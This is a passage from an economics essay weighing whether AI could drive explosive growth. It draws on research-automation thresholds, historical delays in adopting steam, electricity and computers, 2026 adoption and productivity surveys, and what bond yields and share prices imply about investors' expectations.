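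A simplified version of the condition shows why 5 percent could matter. Suppose AI's capacity for research is the product of software efficiency, the computation a dollar buys and the dollars available. Growth then accelerates if the fields' m/b values, each multiplied by the share of that field's research done by AI, add up to more than 1.

| Field | m/b | AI does 15% of all research | AI does all software research, 5% elsewhere |
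|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | 1 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Chips | 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Rest of the economy, with extra investment | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 0.98 | 1.28 |

Automating software research alone brings the total to the borderline, and automating a little chip research as well takes it past. If AI does the same share of the research in every field, the total reaches the borderline when that share is about 15 percent. According to a secondary account of Davidson and colleagues' paper, the threshold in the paper's own model is about 13 percent.

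These thresholds may be too low. The software figure is a guess, because published estimates fall on both sides of 1. The chip figure comes from a period when engineers could still shrink transistors easily. If m/b for chips fell to 1, AI would have to do 40 percent of research in every field before growth accelerated. Even after AI passes the threshold, growth could take many decades to explode if the total is barely above 1.

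The simplified condition also assumes that AI's part of the research can make up for a shortage of human work in the rest. It can't if discovery has weak links of its own. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion provided AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Speed is also central to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which derives its conditions from how fast AI is taking over research. Earlier models of AI improving itself mostly began by assuming that AI already did all the research. People can observe the speed of automation now, so it is more useful to argue about than whether AI will one day do everything.

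### Benjamin Jones's case against explosive growth

Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on weak links with Aghion and Charles Jones, reviewed Davidson's 2021 report. He liked it but thought growth of 30 percent a year was very unlikely.

Jones first objected to Davidson's historical comparison, which held that growth rose tenfold in the past, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise is conceivable. Jones answered that the ratio depends on how close to zero early growth was. If it was 0.03 percent, growth has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300 percent a year plausible. He thought it safer to say that growth once rose by about 3 percentage points and has never risen by anything like 30. Davidson conceded that the ratio is fragile, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's argument to rule out 3 percent growth.

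Jones then noted that 30 percent annual growth would raise income roughly a thousandfold in 25 years. American income per person is now about a hundred times what people need to avoid starving, so income would have to multiply by about ten times as much in those 25 years as it has in all of human history. This is a strong objection to 25 years of explosive growth, but a weaker one to a single decade, in which income would rise fourteenfold.

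Davidson replied that average world income would rise a hundredfold with little new infrastructure if everyone lived like the people who already consume $1 million worth of goods a year. The claim about infrastructure is hard to accept, because rich people spend a lot on large houses in good locations and on other people's time.

The part of Jones's review most relevant to research starts with self-driving cars. AI can replace the driver, but adding more cars doesn't get anyone to work faster and may well cause traffic jams. Large gains in transport would require inventing much faster vehicles. Jones therefore thought explosive growth depended on AI's contribution to invention, and he expected the need for evidence to limit that contribution.

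Any set of facts is compatible with infinitely many theories, so scientists have to collect new facts to choose between them. That takes time however clever the theorist is. If an AI system concluded that it needed a larger version of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, the results would take years. Jones added that physical laws may limit how good some technologies can become.

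He also wrote that machine learning was nowhere close to taking over general cognitive work. That was fair in 2021 but is now badly out of date. His argument about experiments doesn't depend on that claim and holds up much better. If half of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even instant thinking would only double the pace, unless it also led to better experiments or made some of them unnecessary.

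AI sometimes makes slow steps in research unnecessary. Biologists used to spend months working out the shape of a single protein, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 can often predict it from the protein's chemical sequence. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hill and Stein, who found that basic research then increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, compared with those already mapped. But AlphaFold learned from structures that people had spent decades determining in laboratories, and few fields have such a collection.

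Experiments in AI software research run on expensive chips. If AI developers had a million extra AI researchers and no extra computing power, most of the new researchers might be waiting for a turn. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for computing power at leading AI companies. In one version of their calculation, researchers substitute easily, but in another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they hardly substitute at all. So we can't yet tell from the data whether limited computing power would stop the loop that Davidson and colleagues describe.

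### Mathematics as a test

In mathematics, AI has made ideas much easier to find. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 with the company's Claude models.

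The cost was also low. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems given to a model, and puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost between $1,000 and $11,000, which would pay a mathematician for only a short time. An economist who had extended the past trend in mathematical discovery would have been wrong by a wide margin. The nine tenths of the problems left unsolved in that attempt are presumably harder on average, so ideas may keep getting harder to find from this new starting point.

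Mathematics suits AI unusually well because it needs no laboratory, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. A model can easily try thousands of approaches and discard the failures.

Easy checking may not be enough to speed up discovery, though. *Q* (2026), an August note on whether discovery has accelerated, found a sharp rise in newly discovered software vulnerabilities and some acceleration in mathematics. It found no clear acceleration in seven measures of better algorithms, even though a computer can easily check most of those too. One of the seven, the exponent that describes how fast the work of multiplying two large matrices grows with their size, has since fallen dramatically. In November an AI-generated proof from OpenAI settled it at exactly 9/4, down from a record of about 2.37, as Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication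 Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible is the most relevant of the seven to explosive growth, because it resembles the software research that Davidson and colleagues assume AI will take over. By August, AI had made five credited contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. AI companies may have found more improvements and kept them secret, so the public record could understate how fast AI software is improving.

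### Laboratories and GDP

In most of science, the gains so far are much smaller. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week and that they spend most of that time on more research. In a forty-hour week, this would raise research effort by about a fifth. If every researcher gained as much and nothing else held them back, TFP would eventually be 6 or 7 percent higher, a useful gain but small compared with explosive growth.

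Other things do hold scientists back. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Benjamin Jones's argument predicts. Hall likewise reports, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that AI helps researchers less in the laboratory. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed how 1,819 academic scientists use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Nearly all of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but people who sign up for a research version of ChatGPT are likely to be enthusiasts.

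Counting papers would give a more optimistic picture of AI's effect on research. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a finding that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics studied has narrowed by nearly 5 percent. Productive scientists may simply have been quicker to adopt AI. If AI also leads many scientists to the same questions, some of the extra papers will duplicate one another, which lowers m in the equation.

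Even a real burst of discovery can take a long time to raise GDP. A proof adds nothing to GDP until someone uses it to make a product that people buy, or to make an existing one more cheaply. In *The Mathocalypse*, an account of OpenAI's release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results. He has no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once people understood them, as mathematical ideas have before. That is a good reason to value the results, but forecasters can't use it to predict when they will affect GDP.

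The size of the effect will depend heavily on how much of science AI can do without laboratories. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* describes scenarios by Imas and co-authors that range from a doubling of scientific output in some fields to a fifteenfold increase in computer science and statistics, if AI does all the non-physical work. If research effort across the whole economy doubled once and then stopped rising, with m/b at 1/3, TFP would eventually rise by 26 percent, about as much as in 23 years of growth at 1 percent a year. A fifteenfold increase in effort would eventually raise TFP to about 2.5 times its present level, equal to about 90 years of such growth. If most of that gain arrived within a decade, growth would come close to explosive.

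## Expecting AI to spread as slowly as earlier technologies

Economists who expect AI to spread slowly argue by analogy with steam, electricity and computers. These were general-purpose technologies, useful across most of the economy, and firms took decades to get much out of them because they first had to rebuild workplaces and retrain people. AI is also a general-purpose technology, and most firms have hardly begun to reorganise around it, so by this argument they should need decades too. In Karger's survey, slow adoption was the reason economists gave most often for why very capable AI would add so little growth.

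### Steam, electricity and computers

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimated that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its largest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Factory owners benefited most after 1850, when they could buy high-pressure engines that needed much less coal. At its peak, steam added only about 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth.

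The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard example of slow adoption in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Power stations began selling electricity in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not reach half until the early 1920s.

Factory buildings were a large part of the reason. As Rinehart (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate, owners had designed them around a central engine that drove the machines through belts. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few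 owners would tear down a working factory to do this, so most waited until the old one wore out. In the 1920s, TFP in American manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade, and David attributed roughly half of that increase to electric motors.

David wrote about electricity to help explain a puzzle about computers, which the economist Robert Solow had described in 1987: "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The productivity slowdown that began in 1973 lasted until 1995. Labour productivity then grew by nearly 3 percent a year until 2004, as firms connected their computers and used them to manage stock, orders and deliveries. By the end of that period, workers were more than 10 percent more productive than they would have been if the slower growth had continued.

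In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts argues that computers weren't especially slow to raise growth. He finds that information technology was already making a relatively large contribution before 1995, and he thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected more sooner. Computers were still a small part of the country's capital in the 1980s, so even very profitable ones couldn't raise national productivity much. If Crafts is right, some of the delay came from the time firms needed to buy enough computers, and reorganisation explains less of it than David's account suggests.

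The length of the delay also depends on when we start counting:

| Technology | Starting date | Large effect on productivity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1769, Watt's patent | 1850–70 | 80 to 100 years |
| Electricity, United States | 1882, first power stations | 1920s | about 40 years |
| Computers, United States | 1951, first commercial computers | from 1995 | about 45 years |
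| Computers, United States | 1971, first microprocessor | from 1995 | about 25 years |

A delay of 25 to 45 years puts the large gains between 2047 and 2067 if AI arrived with ChatGPT in 2022, or between 2037 and 2057 if it arrived in 2012, when neural networks first clearly beat other methods of recognising images. We can't determine from the analogy alone which arrival date to use.

### The productivity J-curve

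In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained how a valuable new technology can make productivity look worse at first. When a firm reorganises, its employees spend time writing new procedures, cleaning up data and learning new skills. Statisticians count those hours as work but mostly don't count the results as output, although the firm is investing in something that will last. Roughly,

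measured growth = true growth − increase in hidden investment + returns on earlier hidden investment

with the last two terms expressed as shares of output.

Suppose firms divert 1 percent of their resources to reorganising in the first year, 2 percent in the second and 3 percent in every year after that. Each dollar they invest this way yields 20 cents a year from the following year on. Measured output is 1 percent below its old trend in the first year, 1.8 percent below in the second and 2.4 percent below in the third. The diverted share then stays constant while the returns keep growing, so measured output gains 0.6 percentage points a year on the trend. It reaches the trend in the seventh year and then rises above it, so the dip and the longer rise look like a J on a graph.

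Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock-market values to estimate how much hidden investment had accompanied computers and software. Investors valued firms that bought computers at far more than the equipment had cost, presumably because those firms had also built useful skills and procedures. After adding this hidden capital, the economists put American TFP in 2017 about 16 percent above the official level.

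Disappointing productivity figures can't show that a boom is coming, because a technology that never pays off would also lower measured productivity while firms wasted effort on it. The J-curve could easily hide an extra percentage point of growth for some years, but not explosive growth. To hide 20 percentage points of extra growth, firms would have to increase their hidden investment by about 20 percent of GDP every year, and by the fifth year it would take up the whole economy.

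### How the rule has done

In 1990, when productivity figures showed little benefit from computers, David's analogy implied that most of the gains were still to come. Productivity began to grow much faster five years later, which fit the analogy. Economists now use it mainly to argue for caution, but David used it to argue against giving up on computers.

Sceptics of the computer boom were wrong for a while. In 1998, Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. As Smith (2026) points out in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, a productivity boom driven by information technology was already well under way when Krugman wrote that.

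Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, made a more careful argument in 2000. He compared computers and the internet with electricity, the car and indoor plumbing, and judged them much less important. He found that almost all of the lasting productivity revival was in the manufacture of computers and other durable goods, which made up about an eighth of the economy. Over the next few years productivity grew even faster, and shops and other service firms supplied much of the gain. Gordon wrote about this faster growth in a 2003 paper, *Exploding Productivity Growth*.

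After 2004 growth fell back to about its old rate. Gordon had underestimated how far the gains would spread, but he was right that they wouldn't last. David's comparison with electricity was a fairly good guide to when the computer boom would come but a poor guide to how long it would last. Anyone who took it literally and expected computers to support decades of fast growth, as electricity had, was too optimistic.

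Delays have also become shorter. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied fifteen technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and reported in 2010 that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag was more than a century for steamships and less than twenty years for personal computers. An economist who expects AI to take forty years because electricity did ignores this trend.

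However, Comin and Hobijn measured when a technology arrived in a country, which can be long before most people there use it much. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. Faster arrival therefore doesn't guarantee faster gains in productivity.

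### Why AI might spread faster

Factory owners had to wait for power lines and new buildings before they could make good use of electricity, but AI reaches most office workers through the computers, phones and internet connections they already have. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. Part of the reason is that firms had already bought the equipment.

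AI can also do some of the work of installing itself. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's old databases, document the firm's current procedures and teach employees the new ones. Firms that lack skilled programmers could benefit most, and a shortage of these programmers slowed the spread of earlier business software. But someone has to give the system access to confidential records and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

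AI would differ most from earlier technologies if it could take over a person's job without the firm redesigning the work. Firms already know how to give work to remote employees and outside contractors. If an AI system could follow the same instructions, use the same programs and return the same kind of work, a firm could use it in much the same way, and the decades of reorganisation that earlier technologies required would matter far less.

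There are early signs of this for single tasks. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, reported in Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a fifth said AI now handled at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. That is a long way from replacing a whole job, since the people who delegated these tasks still give the instructions and can correct the results. Firms would probably still want to reorganise eventually, because a workplace designed around people would waste much of an AI worker's speed. But they could do so after making the first large gains, whereas factory owners mostly had to reorganise first.

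New firms that start with AI also avoid this problem, because they have no old procedures to replace. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) cites research showing that the number of new AI-related businesses jumped in 2023. Whether such firms can raise national productivity quickly depends on how soon they take customers from established companies.

### What organisations and the law can slow down

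Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will be transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, even though these are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Better AI doesn't help much in such cases, because the remaining obstacles are rules and people's reluctance to accept the technology.

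Liability works in a similar way. If a hospital is liable for a wrong diagnosis, it may require a doctor to approve every AI diagnosis, even after the software has become more accurate than the doctor. Checking takes up the doctor's time, so the hospital saves little. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in fields where mistakes endanger people, use of AI lags decades behind invention. Much office work is outside those fields, so this argument is stronger for medicine than for marketing or bookkeeping.

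Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is ready to replace people in less structured work. They see a widening gap between how well it performs on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If the gap persists, firms will have to build each AI system into a process that people supervise, which is the slow kind of adoption David described.

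But obstacles of this kind can change. Clinical trials take years, so a sceptic might conclude that AI can't bring new medicines to patients quickly. Kapoor and colleagues call this the starting point of the analysis, and ask whether drug testing itself could become faster. It did in 2020, when regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines within a year of the start of development. This was possible because companies ran stages of testing at the same time and governments paid for factories before the results were in. Institutions can move that fast when they have a strong enough reason, but it took a pandemic to persuade them, and large profits from AI might not have the same effect.

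### How widely and how much people use AI

The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 24.6 percent had in the survey for late September and early October 2026, up from 17.3 percent eleven months earlier. At that pace, the share would pass 75 percent in about six years. Use is higher among large firms. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) includes a chart of the same survey in which the recent average for firms with at least 250 employees is 40.7 percent.

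These figures can't be compared with the Bureau's earlier ones, because in late 2025 it stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that the change alone lifted the measured share from about 10 percent to about 18. Because of an executive order, the questionnaire has called AI "Super Intelligence" since October 19, 2026, and the new term may affect the answers again.

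Other surveys give very different numbers, mostly because they count different things. Allen explains that 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with at least 250 are under 1 percent of all firms but employ more than half of the workforce. A count of firms therefore gives a much lower number than a count of workers. The figures below run from access to AI down to the time it saves:

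| Measure, United States | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% | November 2025 |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| Firms that use AI | 24.6% | Early October 2026 |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 5.3% | August 2026 |
| Working hours that generative AI saves | 2.1% | August 2026 |

Most workers are at firms that have adopted AI in some form, yet they use generative AI for only about a twentieth of their working time. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call its use "widespread but shallow" in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* People use it in many occupations, but for most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them use AI at all. Growth has also been uneven. In *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that the share of workers using it rose from 40.7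 percent in November 2025 to 45.2 percent in May 2026, but by August was no higher than it had been in November. Some of the movement is probably survey noise.

Workers estimated the time savings themselves, but the savings are plausible. By their estimates, the work that now takes 5.3 hours with AI would have taken 7.4 hours without it. That is a saving of 28 percent, almost exactly the figure Acemoglu took from early experiments. Total savings are small mainly because people use AI for so little of their work.

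Those savings are also growing slowly. They rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent of working hours between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If workers used all the extra time for equally valuable work, AI added about a third of a percentage point a year to labour productivity growth. This estimate leaves out work that AI systems do without a person, which could become the larger part of the gain.

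*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than 0.5 percent a year. Executives may overlook a gain of 1 or 2 percent, and workers may keep some of the saved time for themselves. The executives' expectations are weak evidence about the 2030s, but they don't suggest that firms are preparing for explosive growth.

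### Building AI and using it

Spending on AI affects GDP in two ways that are easy to confuse. While companies build data centres, they hire builders and buy equipment, which raises demand, but this gain disappears if construction stops. Once the centres are running, AI may help people and machines produce more, and any gain in productivity lasts as long as firms keep using AI well.

Spending on AI construction is already very high. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that the construction will cost an average of 3.6 percent of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That is a larger share than the country spent during its canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. One might therefore expect a large effect on GDP.

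So far, the data-centre boom has added little to American GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the American economy with one that had no such boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. But Furman assumes that three quarters of this extra spending goes to imports, which don't count towards GDP. That leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP for domestic producers, which is close to the full effect of the spending on GDP in the model. Rising share prices have also made households richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total to about 0.6 percent.

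These figures measure how much larger GDP is after about two years of the boom, so the buildout itself has added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. If spending levelled off, the effect on GDP would stop growing. Furman estimates that a collapse of both the construction and stock-market booms would take about half a percentage point off growth in the following year. He presents this as one model's result, and another model might give a different answer.

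Furman leaves productivity gains out of the calculation. He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Brynjolfsson was more confident in February 2026. He thought productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and the economy was moving into the "harvest phase" of the J-curve (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

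The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020 and up from its first estimate of 3.6 percent. Over the past year productivity grew by 2.4 percent. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, well above the 1.5 percent of the previous twelve years but about equal to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

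AI can't explain most of this improvement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve find that productivity growth picked up mostly before generative AI had spread. They judge AI's effect on national productivity small so far but expect it to be large and persistent eventually. The workers' reports fit this judgement. Even if AI had added a third of a point every year since 2019, that would be less than half of the improvement, and ChatGPT didn't exist for the first three of those years.

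### Delay and eventual size

Slow adoption spreads a gain over more years. If AI eventually multiplies output by a factor F, and firms take T years to make full use of it, the average growth it adds is

F^(1/T) − 1

a year. The table shows how much the result depends on each number.

| Eventual gain in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
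| Twofold | 7.2% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Tenfold | 26% | 12% | 6% |
| A hundredfold | 58% | 26% | 12% |

Aghion and Bunel compared AI to electricity, which added about a point a year to growth. If AI's effects were that size, slow adoption would keep growth near its recent rate. But a tenfold gain would add 6 points a year even if it were spread over forty years. So slow adoption alone doesn't justify a forecast of 2 or 3 percent growth in the 2040s. An economist who makes that forecast also needs a reason to think the eventual gain will be fairly small, such as weak links or the difficulty of finding new ideas.

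AI could also start late in a sector and then spread quickly. If laws kept AI out of medicine until 2045 and then changed, hospitals could adopt twenty years of improvements within a few years, and the sector would then grow faster than if they had begun today. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of explosive growth by 2030, but a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts of it by 2045.

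## Reading the answer from interest rates, share prices and bets

The price investors will pay today for a thirty-year government bond depends partly on how rich they expect to be when it is repaid in 2056. If they expected explosive growth, they would have little reason to save, and many would want to borrow against their future income, so lenders could charge very high interest. Long-term interest rates aren't very high, which suggests that investors don't expect explosive growth. Economists who accept this argument can rely on investors' forecasts instead of making their own, because investors lose money when they are wrong.

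### How expected growth raises interest rates

The argument concerns real interest rates, which are what remains after subtracting expected inflation. Suppose a household spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $60,000 next year. An extra dollar is worth less to people when they are richer, and economists usually assume that its value is proportional to 1/C^k, where C is yearly spending. If k is 1, a dollar next year is worth 50/60 of a dollar now, or 83 cents, so the household will lend a dollar only if it gets at least $1.20 back. If it also values next year 1 percent less simply because it comes later, it will want about $1.21. In general,

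1 + r = (1 + d)(1 + g)^k

where r is the real interest rate, d is impatience and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. This is approximately

r = d + k g

If d is 1 percent and k is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 20 percent gives a rate of 21 percent.

Fear of extinction also raises interest rates. A 5 percent chance of extinction each year would add about 5 percentage points to d, because people have less reason to save for a year they might not live to see. High rates could therefore mean that people expect explosive growth or that they fear extinction, while low rates are evidence against both.

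Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a forum post in January 2023, concluding that either transformative AI was unlikely within thirty to fifty years or markets were badly wrong. In a paper later that year, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, they tested whether interest rates follow expected growth, using professional forecasts from up to 89 countries. Each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real interest rate 0.2 to 1 points higher, about half a point on average. If k is 0.5, growth of 20 percent implies a rate of 11 percent, which would still be extraordinary. But growth expectations explained only a small part of the variation in rates, and no country's forecasters expected growth close to 20 percent.

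Chow and colleagues also describe cases in which growth wouldn't raise interest rates. AI might create new goods that people want so much that extra money still matters as much to them when they're richer. Or people might care mainly about how their income compares with their neighbours', so growth that made everyone richer wouldn't reduce their desire to save. Uncertainty can lower rates, because people save more when they fear things will go badly.

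### What current yields rule out

A bond's yield is the yearly return to a buyer who holds it until it falls due. In a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the thirty-year real yield at 2.75 percent, the highest in more than twenty years but within its normal historical range. It had passed 3 percent by August, according to 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验* (2026). The ten-year real yield was 2.92 percent on November 16, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

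Yields can rise even if investors don't expect faster growth. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, blames the government's budget deficit. Analysts at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). The thirty-year yield, not adjusted for inflation, rose by about 0.8 points between the start of the year and early October, based on figures in Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026). A fifth of that is less than 0.2 points, which would correspond to 0.2 to 0.3 points of extra growth a year if k is between 0.5 and 1. This is near the cautious end of economists' forecasts.

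Yields are much less informative about outcomes that investors think possible but unlikely. A bond's price reflects the average value of its repayment across the futures its buyer considers possible. A dollar repaid in a very rich world, or after a disaster that nobody survives, adds almost nothing to that average. A 20 percent chance of such a future can therefore lower the bond's price by at most 20 percent. That would raise the yield on a thirty-year bond by only about 0.7 percentage points, however fast the economy grew.

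The table shows the yields that the formula implies if d is 1 percent and k is 1. Growth is 2 percent a year except in a possible explosive decade, when it is 20 percent.

| Chance of an explosive decade | Ten-year real yield, if the decade starts now | Thirty-year real yield, if it starts in twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 8.4% | 4.8% |
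| 100% | 21% | 9.0% |

If investors thought explosive growth would probably begin now, the ten-year yield would be far above 2.92 percent. But a one-in-five chance of explosive growth after 2046 would raise the thirty-year yield by only 0.6 percentage points. That rise would be very hard to detect, because the thirty-year yield has ranged from −0.6 to 4.4 percent since 1999, according to Commodities Chart's *US 30-Year Treasury Real Interest Rates* (2026).

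Halperin uses interest rates only as a rough check. He thinks they are evidence against growth of 10 to 30 percent soon, but that it would be hard to tell from them whether investors expect 5 percent. He also thinks a rapid acceleration is quite possible in the long run.

### Bond yields when new models come out

The argument assumes that investors have thought about AI's effect on growth. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks for signs of this in government bond yields around the release of new AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Long-term yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they should have risen if the new models had led investors to expect faster growth. Andrews told MIT Sloan that the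 result was "very, very surprising".

Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls with yield changes around thousands of sets of random dates. Falls this large were unlikely to be chance over the fifteen trading days before and after a release, but over thirty days on either side the result was no longer statistically significant. The falls were concentrated around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. If thirty falls of a tenth of a point had all lasted, they would have lowered yields by three points, yet long-term real yields were higher at the end of 2025 than in late 2022. Either many of the falls later reversed or other forces more than offset them.

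In the simplest model, with k at 2, the falls imply that each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Alternatively, investors may have become slightly less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of a world in which everyone has all they want.

Yields could also fall because the gains from faster growth are shared unevenly. If AI makes shareholders rich but threatens wages, workers have good reason to save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the summary of a paper by Caleb Maresca in which investors differ in this way. In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If Maresca is right, low rates are compatible with almost explosive growth, as long as most of the gains go to people who don't determine the price of safe bonds.

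Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. Yields fell after companies released models that only they could run, but rose after releases of models that anyone could download. Investors may expect freely available models to spread the gains more widely, but there were so few releases that the difference could have other causes.

Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that good news about AI makes government debt safer because faster economic growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would lower yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully took it into account. In the three days around 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by about 0.07 points, a tenth of that. By their arithmetic, investors would have raised their growth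 forecasts by only about 0.01 points a year after a typical release.

Investors do seem to pay attention to AI, then, but we can't tell from these reactions whether they expect it to raise growth.

### Whether a well-informed minority could move bond prices

Suppose a few investors knew that explosive growth was coming. They could borrow government bonds, sell them, and buy them back after the price fell. They wouldn't have to wait for the growth, only for other investors to change their minds. If the thirty-year yield rose from 3 to 9 percent, a bond that makes a single payment after thirty years would lose more than 80 percent of its value. This chance to profit is the best reason to think that prices already reflect what the best-informed people know.

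But the minority could easily lose money first. If the yield fell by one point before it rose, the price of the same bond would rise by about 35 percent, and the investors might have to close their position at a loss. They would also be trading in a market with about $32 trillion of American government debt. Buying shares in AI companies is a more obvious way to profit from the same belief. Halperin notes that people in San Francisco have already bet tens of billions of dollars on their belief.

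AI companies' own borrowing does push up interest rates. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta sold nearly $220 billion of bonds between January and mid-August 2026, about twice as much as in all of 2025. Their managers evidently expect high profits, but a company can expect high profits without expecting the whole economy to grow explosively.

### What share prices measure

Share prices are even harder to interpret. A share's price is roughly

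price = next year's dividend / (r + x − g)

where x is the extra return that investors want for taking risk, and g is the growth of dividends. If dividends grow as fast as consumption, we can replace r with d + k g, and the denominator becomes

d + x + (k − 1) g

If k is 1, growth doesn't affect the price, because faster growth raises both future dividends and the interest rate that investors use to value them, and the two effects cancel. With k at 2, d at 1 percent and x at 4 percent, raising growth from 2 to 20 percent lowers the price from about 14 times the dividend to 4 times. If k is below 1, faster growth raises the price. The formula assumes that growth lasts forever, but the two effects would also work in opposite directions in a shorter boom.

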